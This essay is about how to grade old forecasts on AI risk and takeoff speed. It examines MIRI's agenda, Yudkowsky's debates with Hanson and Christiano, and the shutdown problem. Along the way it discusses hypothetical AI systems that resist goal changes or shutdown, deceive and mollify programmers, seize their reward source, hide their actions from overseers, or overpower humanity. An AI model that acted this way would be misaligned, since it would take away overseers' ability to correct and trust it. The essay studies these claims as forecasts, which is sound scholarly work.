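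They assessed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions more rigorously. They split the many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements, which nine volunteers assessed in random order. The volunteers rated the statements "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of the 531 assessments, "false" or "weakly false" in 46%, and unclassifiable in 11%. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct, or 127 out of 147. A list like this would have been harder to make for Dreyfus, because his claims were mixed in with his arguments and mostly undated, but it would have shown which claims the verdict was based on.

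### An extraction from MIRI's agenda

In the 2014 version of the agenda, the section on error-tolerant agents (agents that let people correct them) has 30 sentences, not counting references to further reading. Eighteen of them pose research problems, describe the state of the research, or say what researchers and designers need to do. One is a definition, and one describes how people corrected AI systems at the time. Five say that something could or may happen, or would be worse in some circumstances. The other five commit Soares and Fallenstein to a view of how AI systems behave. Another reader might classify two or three sentences differently, but the proportions would be much the same.

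Two of the five claims are about default incentives, namely that agents will want to preserve their own preferences and that it takes special care to avoid incentives to manipulate and deceive. A third is that optimisation processes often find unexpected solutions. The other two are that two remedies would fail, penalties for deception and moral uncertainty, a design in which an AI is unsure what is valuable and learns it from people.

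The sentence about preserving preferences needs the most work because "agents" could mean two things. If it means idealised agents that choose whatever best serves a fixed goal, the claim nearly follows from the definition, since changing the goal would make the agent serve it less well, and nothing OpenAI's models do could count against it. If it means any sufficiently capable AI system, then a capable system built without special precautions would count against the claim if it were indifferent to its developers changing its goals. Both senses go on the list. Even in the second sense, the claim is about incentives, and a system can have an incentive without acting on it, so good behaviour is only weak evidence against the claim, particularly if the system had no opportunity to misbehave.

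The sentence on moral uncertainty is more specific. Soares and Fallenstein expected that an AI of this kind would learn from people but resist changes to the framework it learned with, even if that framework was flawed. A capable system of this design that accepted such changes would be evidence against their forecast. A judge would first have to decide whether any existing system has this design, and should record that decision separately from the verdict.

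One of the strongest commitments in the agenda appears in the section on world-models, in a discussion of a formula that scores agents by how much reward they collect through their observations. Soares and Fallenstein thought that high-scoring agents would probably seize control of their own source of reward. Punishing them for trying, they wrote, "would only incentivize the agent to deceive and mollify the programmers" until it was able to gain a decisive advantage. If developers punished such an agent, and it was highly capable but gave up trying, that would count against the claim. The sentence about punishment contains no "may" or "could", but it is easy to overlook because the surrounding pages are about how to define a mathematical problem.

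The two sections on agent design also contain eleven boxes headed "Technical problem", each with at least one question. One question is how an agent can trust others that reason as it does without running into paradoxes of self-reference. This is difficult because Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on formal proof cannot verify a successor that reasons in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein defended formal logic as a good place to start studying the problem, and suggested that AIs might use something like it for their most critical decisions, but they accepted in the same passage that practical agents would eventually have to reason about their successors under uncertainty. A reader in 2026 would therefore be misreading the question if they took it as a forecast that advanced AI would think in formal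 proofs, and marked it wrong because language models do not.

But questions can carry assumptions. In the revised introduction, Soares and Fallenstein ask why the research should start so early "if smarter-than-human AI is likely to be decades away". The quoted clause could be their own view of the timing or an objection they expected from readers. A few paragraphs later they say the research would be useful whether such systems arrive in ten years or a hundred, so it is safest to record the sentence as ambiguous.

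The agenda's main forecast, stated in the 2014 introduction, is that foundational research possible at the time "will make it easier to develop aligned systems in the future". If developers aligned smarter-than-human systems without any help from that research, this would count against the forecast. Whether the research helped will be hard to judge, but the forecast is more central to the agenda than any of the five sentences about how AI systems behave, and a list that left it out would misrepresent the text.

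### Cherry-picked failures and claims that are easy to grade

Even careful extraction reveals little about an author's general reliability if someone chose the text because its forecasts failed. Garfinkel argued in 2022 that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other smart people who had thought about the subject at length. He supported this with a list that he headed "cherry-picked examples". He considered two of them fairly clear-cut. The first was Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", which he expected to cause human extinction by default. The second was his 2001 forecast about transhuman AI. Other examples were open to dispute, such as Yudkowsky's view in 2008 that a small team with little computing power might suddenly produce a world-changing AI.

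Garfinkel wrote that a fuller survey would "surely give a more positive impression". He thought cherry-picking was normally bad, but hoped it was fair for someone who was already very highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that almost anyone without such a list of failures had never made big claims. For people who break new ground, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker was a separate question from whether his probabilities deserved unusual weight. Garfinkel answered Ngo on probabilities, but Ngo's point about selection is still valid, because counting failures without counting attempts favours people who say little.

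Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky had been barely twenty in 1999 and had since disowned his views from that time. The commenter added that the disputed examples were ongoing disagreements and that one could compile a similar list about any prominent figure. Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned Yudkowsky's age, that a belief someone founds an institute on is not like a passing opinion, and that old forecasts are less ambiguous to judge than recent ones. The same commenter also quoted words from the 2001 passage that Garfinkel had left out. The passage began "Our best guess" and called the dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. The forecast still failed, but it reads as less confident with those words included, which is a good reason to copy the sentences around a claim too.

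Garfinkel later explained how he had found his examples, and called leaving this out of the post a significant oversight. Some years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and had come to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage. He picked the first examples that came to mind. He then realised he could not show that these had been Yudkowsky's main beliefs, and he did not want to spend the time on a thorough count, so he dropped any claim that the examples were representative and labelled them cherry-picked. He said he might now remove one, but he still thought the record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic predictions.

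The label was honest, but the examples still aren't a representative sample. They show that Yudkowsky made some confident forecasts that failed, but not how often he did so. Garfinkel could have turned his original idea into a proper rule by taking, for each period of Yudkowsky's career, the belief about technology that most guided his work, whether or not it came true. Someone with no stake in the argument could have identified those beliefs from what Yudkowsky wrote at the time.

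Selection can also occur when nobody is looking for failures. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay that made many predictions about AI over the following years. Two years later, a scorecard covering eight of them listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Its compiler acknowledged that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which biases any scorecard towards quantitative claims and away from strategic ones that may matter more.

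Grading only an essay's concrete claims can greatly bias its accuracy score. Suppose an essay makes 10 concrete claims, 8 of them true, and 20 vague ones, 5 of them true. Grading only the concrete claims gives 80% accuracy, but the figure for the whole essay is 13 out of 30, or 43%. If the vague claims were true more often than the concrete ones, the same practice would understate the author's accuracy. Most theoretical essays contain far more vague claims than Aschenbrenner's does, so anyone who scores one should always report how many claims could not be graded.

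The scorecard's compiler marked only one prediction as wrong, namely that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. On a narrow reading, Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would remain proprietary, which was still true in 2026. The compiler chose a broader reading, on which capable AI would not spread so widely, because the essay's advice about guarding AI companies' secrets depended on it. Anyone could have made that argument from the text in 2024, but only documents from that year can settle whether readers at the time understood him that way.

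## Using records and rival readings from the time

Records from the time often disagree. An author may make a claim in an essay, soften it when answering a critic, put it more boldly in a private chat, and remember it differently ten years later. Anyone using these records has to rank them by trustworthiness before looking at what they contain, because otherwise they can choose the one that supports the verdict they favour.

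Takeoff, AI's passage from weak to overwhelming capability, is a good case to try this on. People disagree about how long it would take. In 2008 Yudkowsky published a picture of a scale of intelligence, with the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. Some people now read it as part of a forecast that takeoff would last days or months. Others think it was only about how far intelligence can extend above the human level, not about speed.

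### Ranking the records

The text as first published ranks highest among the sources, because it is what readers are scoring and what people at the time could check, argue with and act on. If the wording is clear, evidence that the author privately meant something else doesn't change the public forecast, though it may change our opinion of the author.

The next source is the author's replies to objections at the time, which can settle what an ambiguous sentence meant. Critics often ask what a later reader wants to know, such as how fast "fast" is, and the author has to answer without knowing what will happen. But authors under pressure sometimes retreat to a weaker claim and return to the stronger one later, so a reply can't override a clear statement. If the author withdraws a claim, the reader should keep it on the list and add the date of the withdrawal.

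Private letters, chat logs and mailing-list posts rank third. They are often franker than essays and more likely to contain a number. But people write them in haste, many get lost, and whoever publishes the rest may leave some out. They are better evidence of what an author believed than of what the essay conveyed. They can outrank a public reply if the reply was evasive, or if the essay's first readers came from the same mailing list and knew how the author used a term there.

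The fourth-ranked evidence is how informed readers understood the text at the time. It matters because a published claim shapes what people expect, whatever its author meant. However, readers make mistakes, and ten people repeating one summary count as one source. Readers' understanding should outrank the author's private remarks if supporters and opponents independently interpreted a passage the same way and the author replied to them without correcting that interpretation.

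Recollections after the event rank last among these sources. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered their own forecasts within months, even though they had no reputations to protect. A recollection deserves more weight when it leads to a document that others can check, or when it counts against the person offering it. For example, Yudkowsky has said that he would not have predicted AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. A recollection can also outweigh the text when it is the only evidence that a line was a joke.

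### Skinner on reading later ideas into earlier authors

The historian Quentin Skinner gave the classic warning about this kind of work in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), where he criticised historians for crediting old writers with "anticipations" of later doctrines. One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a medieval political writer who contrasted the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars had debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But that doctrine is about protecting political freedom, and it grew out of an account of the fall of the Roman Republic first proposed about two centuries after his death. Marsilius was following Aristotle and writing about something else. Skinner thought that even the scholars who denied that Marsilius founded the doctrine had gone wrong, because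 they argued from his text instead of pointing out that he could not have meant to join a debate that did not yet exist.

Skinner went further and called it meaningless to say that Locke's theory of signs anticipated Berkeley's metaphysics, since Locke can hardly have intended to anticipate Berkeley. This objection is less of a problem for forecasts, because Yudkowsky and Omohundro did intend to describe future machines, but it still applies to the details. Nobody in 2008 could have meant to take a side on whether language models improve smoothly as companies train them with more computing power. A reader may ask whether a 2008 essay has implications for that dispute, but should not claim that its author had a view on it.

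Ranking the text first is compatible with another of Skinner's arguments, that studying the text alone is not enough. The ranking gives the published wording the most weight but still allows other evidence to help interpret it. Skinner held that to understand a statement one must also know how its author meant the audience to take it. He thought social context helps to decide what an author could have been trying to communicate to that audience, but not that it determines what the text means.

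Skinner also warned against assuming that an author's works form a consistent system, because apparent contradictions may be real. Locke, for example, defended authoritarian politics in his earliest works, and historians who call him simply a liberal have to ignore this. Someone who compares what Yudkowsky wrote about takeoff in 2006, 2008 and 2021 may likewise find that he had more than one view.

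### Edits, prefaces and archived copies

The original wording of an online essay can take some work to find. Yudkowsky published the village-idiot picture in a blog post on 23 May 2008, according to *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, part of a series that revisited his old posts in order. The copy of *My Childhood Role Model* at Read the Sequences is from a later book edition. That copy is good enough for the general argument, but anyone whose verdict depends on a single word should compare it with the original.

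An archived copy shows a page's wording on the day it was captured, which may not be the original wording. If the earliest capture of a 2008 post is from 2013, the author could have changed the post without saying so in the five years between. Replies from the time can help, because a critic who quoted a sentence in the week it appeared preserved its original wording.

Wikis are easier to check because they record each change. The log for *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki page on Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about takeoff, gives the size of every edit and often a short reason. One editor moved the e-book to the top, and another added a 2017 essay by Yudkowsky about a later Go program. Without the log, a reader could mistake the page's current reading list for a record of what people thought relevant in 2008.

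Collected editions have a similar problem. The archived edition of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky contains their 2008 posts, a live debate from 2011, and later summaries and papers, so each piece needs its own date. A preface added later, such as the one Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 for "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", counts as a recollection even though it appears above the original text.

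### What economic historians found in the business press

Economic historians have already tried to recover expectations from texts that contain few numbers. American prices fell sharply after 1929, but nobody at the time surveyed people about whether they expected this. Their expectations matter because people who expect deflation have good reason not to borrow and spend. Someone who borrows at 2% while prices fall by 10% pays about 13% in real terms.

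Nelson (1991), in *Was the Deflation of 1929–1930 Anticipated?*, examined the business press from June 1929 to December 1930. According to Romer and Romer (2013), in *The Missing Transmission Mechanism in the Monetary Explanation of the Great Depression*, Nelson found that professional observers expected deflation by the summer of 1930 at the latest. They thought this study perhaps more convincing than two well-known statistical studies. One used commodity futures prices and concluded that people did not expect the deflation, at least before 1931. In the other, *Prices during the Great Depression*, Cecchetti (1992) concluded that from late 1930, and possibly from late 1929, people could have anticipated deflation three to six months ahead. This doesn't show that they did anticipate it, because a modern statistical method may find a pattern that nobody at the time was looking for.

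Mathy and Stekler (2017), in *Was the Deflation of the Depression Anticipated?*, also used the press but reached the opposite conclusion to Nelson. They began with the forecasting manuals of the 1920s and early 1930s, to learn how people then made forecasts. Forecasters believed the economy moved in regular cycles, so they expected business activity to rise whenever it was below normal. They assumed the general price level would move with activity and did not forecast it separately. This assumption was reasonable, since prices and activity had a correlation of 0.58 between 1920 and 1929.

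Mathy and Stekler then scored statements about the economy in the *New York Times* and the *Commercial and Financial Chronicle*, with separate scores for present and future conditions. "Vigorous recovery" scored +1, a mild decline −¼, and the worst downturn in American history −2. The scores for the present had a correlation of 0.91 with industrial production, but the scores for the future had a correlation of only 0.17 with what the Federal Reserve's bulletin later reported, because from early 1930 the press kept expecting a recovery that did not come. Mathy and Stekler inferred that people who expected output to rise and believed that prices moved with output could not have expected prices to keep falling.

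That inference doesn't use anything the newspapers wrote about prices. Romer and Romer looked for direct statements in *Business Week* from 1930 and 1931. On 1 January 1930 the magazine expected prices that year to be "somewhat, but not much, lower". A week later it described how prices might rise sharply in the spring. They concluded that the magazine did not consistently expect much deflation in the first half of 1930. They also concluded that professional observers did expect deflation during the central years of the downturn, largely because of tight credit.

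Direct statements about prices deserve more weight than an inference from statements about output, although *Business Week* was only one magazine. The findings may also conflict less than they seem to. Nelson's period ended in 1930, and a businessman could have expected a few more months of falling prices followed by a recovery. He would count as expecting deflation in Nelson's study, but not as expecting the long decline that Mathy and Stekler asked about.

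People who read a fast takeoff into the village-idiot picture make the same kind of inference as Mathy and Stekler. They infer how quickly AI would move beyond human intelligence from a claim about how much room there is above it. That inference depends on a further belief, for example that an AI would rapidly improve itself, and they need evidence from that period that Yudkowsky held it. They also need to check what the words meant. Romer and Romer warn that "deflation" in documents from the 1930s sometimes means falling prices and sometimes the policies that cause them, and "fast" is at least as ambiguous.

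A conclusion is safer when records with different weaknesses agree. In *A New Paper on the Short, But Sweet, 1933 Recovery*, on his blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner describes a study by Jalil and Rua, who argued that Americans suddenly began to expect inflation in the spring of 1933. News coverage of inflation jumped in April, and five independent forecasters started predicting it in April and May. Share prices also rose after each of five events that made inflation more likely. Any one of these records could be misleading, but all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction in the same few weeks.

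### Checking recovered forecasts against real ones

Researchers could use the minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, to test whether this kind of recovery works. Stekler and Symington (2016), in *Evaluating qualitative forecasts*, studied the minutes from 2006 to 2010 and turned the committee's remarks about the economy into numerical indexes. They found that the committee examined a great deal of data, including the indicators that usually foreshadow a change in the economy, but did not predict the Great Recession or recognise it quickly.

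The Federal Reserve's staff also write numerical forecasts for the committee in a document known as the Greenbook, which stays confidential for years. *Eliciting GDP Forecasts from the FOMC's Minutes Around the Financial Crisis* (Ericsson, 2015) reinterprets the indexes from an early version of the Stekler and Symington study as forecasts and finds that they had only minor bias. The indexes could also be used to infer the Greenbook's forecasts of economic growth years before their release. A reader can therefore recover a forecast quite well from words alone, even when the forecast was poor.

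Forecasts are harder to recover from essays on AI than from Federal Reserve minutes. According to a Federal Reserve (2016) note on these indexes, the committee sees the Greenbook before it meets, and the minutes contain information about it. Stekler and Symington were thus working from a document whose writers had seen numbers. Yudkowsky may never have had a number for takeoff that anyone could recover. For an essayist, the closest equivalent to the Greenbook would be bets and private estimates from the same years.

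*Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a more general test of historians' readings, in which they predict what unseen evidence will show before they look at it. One historian had concluded that the personal relationship between Churchill and Roosevelt effectively settled the issue of Britain's First World War debts in 1940. Archives later showed that the debts went on causing diplomatic tension for decades.

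Gill and colleagues suggest four ways to run such tests. Historians could end an article with specific predictions and their confidence in each, or publish a report of their predictions before visiting an archive. They could also look for such predictions in other people's published work and check them when new evidence appears. Or someone could organise a tournament in which historians guess the contents of documents that only the organisers have seen. Gill and colleagues have no results yet, and they warn against assuming that historians would do well. In one study they cite, social scientists were no better than ordinary Americans at predicting how society would change in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

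This test would suit the dispute about takeoff. Before opening an archive of old comments, a reader could write down what they would expect to find there under each interpretation. If Yudkowsky expected takeoff within months, he should have objected when someone suggested it would take twenty years. If he was making no claim about speed, he should have corrected people who said he expected it within weeks. Blind readers are also easier to find for this test, because most people know roughly how AI has developed since 2008 but few know what a particular reply from that year contains.

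### What the village-idiot picture claims

In the May 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he often drew the picture in lectures on the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. In everyday life, he wrote, intelligence seems to range from the village idiot to Einstein. His own scale placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left-hand end, and the line continued far to the right. He argued that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the gap between any two people is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee. When he showed the picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right.

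The essay gives no date for advanced AI and no rate of progress. The closest it comes is a calculation that someone who needs five minutes for an important insight could in theory have 5,760 a month. That calculation concerns how quickly a mind might think, not how long it would take to build one. Some early comments at Overcoming Bias, the blog where the post appeared, also discussed the scale of intelligence. One commenter doubted that intelligence is a single quantity, and another thought that even the distance from a mouse to Einstein was tiny.

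Readers in 2008 also knew that chess programs had taken about thirty years to go from amateur level to beating the world champion in 1997. If Yudkowsky had meant that machines cross the human range quickly in every skill, his claim would already have been false. Judged on the essay alone, the weak reading is therefore better. On that reading, he claimed only that there is a lot of room above the human level and that the differences between people are small by comparison.

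However, Yudkowsky had already connected the same comparison with speed in his 2006 chapter. He imagined AI creeping past mice and chimpanzees while people went on calling it dumb, then going from below the village idiot to beyond Einstein in about a month. He didn't find this exact scenario plausible, mainly because he did not expect self-improvement to proceed at a steady creep. Since he doubted the steadiness rather than the month, a reader of the chapter could reasonably see a fast takeoff in the picture, but it would be wrong to quote the month without his disclaimer.

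### The 2008 debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky was much more specific in his debate with Hanson in late 2008. He thought a fast, local increase in AI capability was likely, and said that by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. This would produce an AI far smarter than anything else around, which could quickly develop technology that would take people decades, probably including molecular-scale machines.

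He also wrote, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, that his core argument did not depend on a takeoff lasting a week, and that one lasting two years would still support it. The list should include both this statement and his forecast of "weeks or hours", because they separate what he thought likely from how slow takeoff could be without undermining his argument. A critic who quotes only the forecast makes a two-year takeoff seem to refute everything he believed, and a defender who quotes only the two years hides what he expected.

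In the same post, takeoff starts when an AI becomes able to improve itself strongly and keep doing so. Yudkowsky thought an AI would reach this point by the time it was slightly beyond human level and could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before then. This suggests an intermediate reading, in which progress may be slow until an AI reaches this threshold, but takeoff is fast after that.

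Hanson expected change to take decades, and thought the first human-level AIs would be copies of human brains running on computers. He also doubted that any single project would leave the rest of the world behind, because he thought many firms would share and trade improvements. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander summarised Yudkowsky's side as a process lasting from a few hours to a few years, "depending on what point you measured from". Such a late summary is weak evidence about 2008, but it fits both of Yudkowsky's statements from the debate.

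Alexander had also written about takeoff in 2015, well before language models could do useful work. He explained that Bostrom and others worried about a "hard takeoff". In his example, an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous and very hard maths problem, and started building a ring around the sun. He presented this as a possibility, but it shows that an informed and sympathetic reader in 2015 thought the concern was about a takeoff that lasts weeks and starts from an AI that can do no intellectual work.

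### Shlegeris's recollection

In 2025 people argued online about whether the picture had aged badly. Adam Scholl defended it on the weak reading, as a point about the vast space above human intelligence. Another defender pointed out that language models could barely reason until December 2024, yet two systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad eight months later. This person suggested that the picture would have aged well if AI went beyond human understanding within a couple of years.

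Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIRI, remembered a much stronger claim. He said he had understood Yudkowsky to mean that AI would go from "almost totally incapable of intellectual work" to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months (the strong reading). He added that many predictions people around MIRI made back then only make sense if one believes that claim, and he wished they had all been clearer about what they were predicting.

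This ranks last because it is a recollection. By 2025 Shlegeris had seen several years of capable language models that had not taken over the world, which could have made him remember the old claim as more extreme than it was. But older records support much of what he said. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" from 2008 matches the speed he described, and Alexander's cow matches the starting point. Shlegeris was also criticising a group he had belonged to, so he is less likely to have been flattering himself.

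Shlegeris's testimony is most useful as evidence that someone inside MIRI still had the strong reading in mind years after the debate. It is least reliable about the starting point, because Yudkowsky's definition of "fast" doesn't include one, and the threshold in his list of positions might describe a fairly capable AI. Anyone can test Shlegeris's claim that other predictions depended on the strong reading by going back to those predictions, without relying on his memory.

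### The 2021 exchange with Christiano

Yudkowsky had a second long argument about takeoff with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In a 2018 essay, Christiano had argued for a slow takeoff, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one year. He thought AI would have an enormous economic impact before anyone built a superintelligence. In late 2021 MIRI published conversations between them, many of them from private chats.

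Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Christiano made more detailed forecasts. He expected companies to keep spending more on AI, and nearly all profits from AI to come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. He would not have been very surprised if a company spent a billion dollars a year on a technology and its profits then jumped from nothing to a billion a year, but he thought it would be crazy for a billion dollars of spending to produce a hundred billion a year in revenue.

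The disagreement was mainly about what the first version of a powerful new system could do. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked about a possible algorithm that could reason about science as well as a person without huge computing power. He suggested that if such an algorithm exists, it exists regardless of how gradual past innovations have been. Christiano answered this kind of argument by saying that a prototype would not be enough to take over the world, and that a giant laboratory would have to spend years improving it.

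Yudkowsky still thought at least one stage might take only hours. He wrote that an AI that can hide only 95% of the meaning of its actions from its programmers will come before one that can hide its actions completely, though "perhaps only 2 hours earlier". Both AIs would already be very capable, so the remark supports the intermediate reading better than the strong one.

The chats also show how each man interpreted events as they happened. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky called one piece of news "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his own. Another time he wrote that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from far less play, would falsify Christiano's view of current AI if the report was true. He admitted he was struggling to find out how much play an earlier program had needed. These reactions were hasty, but nobody could have adjusted them to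 fit events in 2025 or 2026.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on bets, partly because Yudkowsky thought they would both forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky should not later cite those years as support. They did bet on whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Yudkowsky won, which is evidence that Christiano underestimated progress in mathematics. But both men thought the event unlikely, and neither had said that takeoff speed depended on it.

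### When people misquote the critics

Critics of the old essays can be misquoted too. In 2022 Christiano mentioned two of Yudkowsky's predictions that he thought relevant to how science works, describing Yudkowsky as "incorrectly predicting" that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson and "expressing the view" that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. A later writer said Christiano had called the small-group claim a failed prediction. A commenter objected that "incorrectly" applied only to the Higgs boson. The writer agreed and changed the text to say that Christiano had offered the small-group claim as evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement.

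The commenter was right about the grammar, and the date supports the correction. Nobody had built the kind of AI in question by 2022, so the claim about who would build it could not yet have failed. Christiano did say elsewhere that the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looked, "if anything", even more improbable and crazy than it had at the time of the debate, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. He was judging how likely the idea was, so a reader should not record his remark as a report that the prediction had failed.

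The date of Christiano's source also matters. He cited page 436, which in the collected edition is part of the 2011 live debate, and noted that Yudkowsky had expressed the view in many places. Attributing the claim to Yudkowsky in 2008 requires finding it in something he wrote that year.

### How the claims stand in late 2026

The records support different claims about speed, and they start the clock at different points:

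| Record | How long takeoff lasts | Where it starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter | About a month, in a scenario he doubted as described | Below the village idiot |
| His essay of May 2008 | Not stated | Not stated |
| His side of the 2008 debate | Weeks or hours expected; two years would still support his argument | When an AI can strongly improve itself |
| Alexander in 2015, on the worry of Bostrom and others | A month, as an example | An AI as smart as a cow |
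| Shlegeris in 2025, on his time at MIRI | Days, weeks or months | An AI almost incapable of intellectual work |

Every reading includes the claim that there is a lot of room above human intelligence and that AI need not stop near the level of the cleverest people. Events up to late 2026 support this claim, at least for particular skills. Programs play chess and Go far better than any person. AI's gold-medal results at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad are weaker evidence, because some human contestants win gold every year. The claim remains untested at the right-hand end of Yudkowsky's scale, where he put minds with brains the size of planets.

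The strong reading has failed for the kind of AI that companies built. Language models have been doing useful intellectual work for several years without overpowering humanity, so they can no longer go from incapable to dominant in only months. The defender who cited the eight months before the Olympiad result was comparing two models that could both already write and program. No AI has made a jump like the one in Alexander's example, from a cow's intelligence to building a ring around the sun in a month.

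The failure of the strong reading does not by itself show that Hanson and Christiano were right. Hanson expected uploaded brains to come first, and they did not, though he could still be right that the whole transition will take decades. Christiano was right that spending on AI would keep growing and that AI would have large economic effects before any superintelligence. One participant in the 2025 discussion reread part of the 2021 exchange and thought Christiano looked mildly better overall, but found it hard to judge because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

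The intermediate reading could still be right, since an AI might yet cross a threshold and become overwhelmingly capable within weeks, even after years of gradual progress. Yudkowsky's remark about textbooks gives some reason to doubt it, because current models can write a competent textbook on AI. If that is all he meant, they have passed the latest point at which he expected takeoff to begin. But he may have meant that an AI would have to work out the theory for itself, in which case they may not have reached that point. It is unclear from the 2008 post which he meant.

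## Separating conditional from categorical claims

Yudkowsky's forecast of a fast takeoff is conditional, because he measured the takeoff from the point when an AI becomes able to strongly improve itself. Omohundro, Soares and Fallenstein also attached conditions to many of their claims, often in only a word or two. A reader will judge such a claim wrong too early if they overlook its condition, and will never judge it wrong if they rely on the condition too heavily.

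### What "if A, then E" commits an author to

Call the antecedent A, and call the event that should follow from it E. Someone who writes "if A, then E" is committed to a high value for P(E|A), the probability of E given that A holds. That person need not think that A is likely, or that E is. A standard formula connects the three:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E|A) + P(not A) × P(E|not A)

Suppose an author in 2010 is 90% sure that a self-improving AI would escape its makers' control. He thinks there is a 30% chance that someone builds one by 2030, and a 5% chance that some other AI escapes by then if nobody does. His probability for an escape by 2030 is

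0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305.

He is therefore very confident of the conditional but still expects no escape. Essayists rarely state how likely E is without A. If this author had omitted that figure, a reader could only have placed his P(E) between 0.27 and 0.97. A reader who shortens "if A, then E" to "E" is therefore mostly inventing the forecast.

Two people who disagree about P(E|A), the probability of E given A, can bet on E and agree to return all stakes if A doesn't happen. A judge can treat a conditional claim the same way, marking it right or wrong only if A holds and otherwise listing it as untested.

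Elementary logic has a different rule, the material conditional, which has the advantage that it classifies every conditional as true or false. Under this rule, "if A, then E" is false only when A is true and E is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Nobody built a superintelligence by 2020, so "if anyone builds a superintelligence by 2020, everyone will die" and "if anyone builds a superintelligence by 2020, nobody will die" both count as true. An author who had published both would be credited with two correct forecasts.

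Counting a conditional as true whenever its antecedent is false inflates an author's score. Suppose an author made twenty conditional claims, the antecedent held for two of them, and E followed in one of those two cases. He scores 19 out of 20 if the claims are read as material conditionals, but one out of two under the bettors' rule, with eighteen untested. A person can also be confident in a material conditional while thinking E unlikely given A. The conditional's probability is 1 − P(A) × (1 − P(E|A)), so someone who puts P(A) at 5% and P(E|A) at only 10% should still be 95.5% sure of it. Few people would use this rule on purpose, but people do something close to it when they count it in an author's favour that nobody has refuted his warnings.

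The theorems of agent foundations are conditionals too. The antecedent is the list of assumptions, and P(E|A) is exactly 1. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Thornley imagined an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. One of his six assumptions is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result. If such an agent prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed.

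Only the further claim that people will build agents that satisfy the assumptions could turn out wrong, and it needs its own entry on the list of commitments. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI might similarly prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked.

### Space travel and climate models

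In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door", cash on delivery, and "It's yours when you pay for it." A study of old forecasts graded this as a failed prediction of commercial flights between planets. One reader objected that the claim was conditional and meant that the technology would be available to anyone willing to fund it. The person who compiled the data replied that people pay cash on delivery for ordinary, affordable goods, so "you" had to mean a consumer, not a government.

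Both readings have some support in the text and its later editions. The sentence comes from a discussion of old people retiring to the Moon, which suggests that Heinlein meant mass travel. But in 1965 he added that "now we are paying for it and the cost is high", which suggests that he counted government spending as payment. This remark supports the conditional reading but also creates a problem for it, because if governments were already paying in 1965, the condition was met, and still nobody has travelled to another planet. The reader who proposed the conditional reading noticed this himself. A defender could say that nobody has paid the full price, but Heinlein didn't name one.

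Climate scientists have handled the same problem better because they had numbers for the antecedent. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. Each projection was conditional on an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people would emit. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 agreed with observations. The paper then compared how much warming each model gave for a certain change in the Earth's energy balance, which removes most of the effect of wrong guesses about emissions. On that measure, 14 agreed.

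Both counts are worth reporting. Ten out of 17 is the right figure for someone in 1990 who wanted to know how warm 2017 would be, because that forecast required good guesses about emissions as well as good physics. The higher figure is better evidence of whether the modellers understood the climate. If Hausfather and colleagues had reported only the higher figure, readers might have suspected them of blaming every miss on the inputs. The correction is fair here because the modellers had published their assumptions, others had estimated the real values, and Hausfather and colleagues treated every projection the same way, including those that already looked good.

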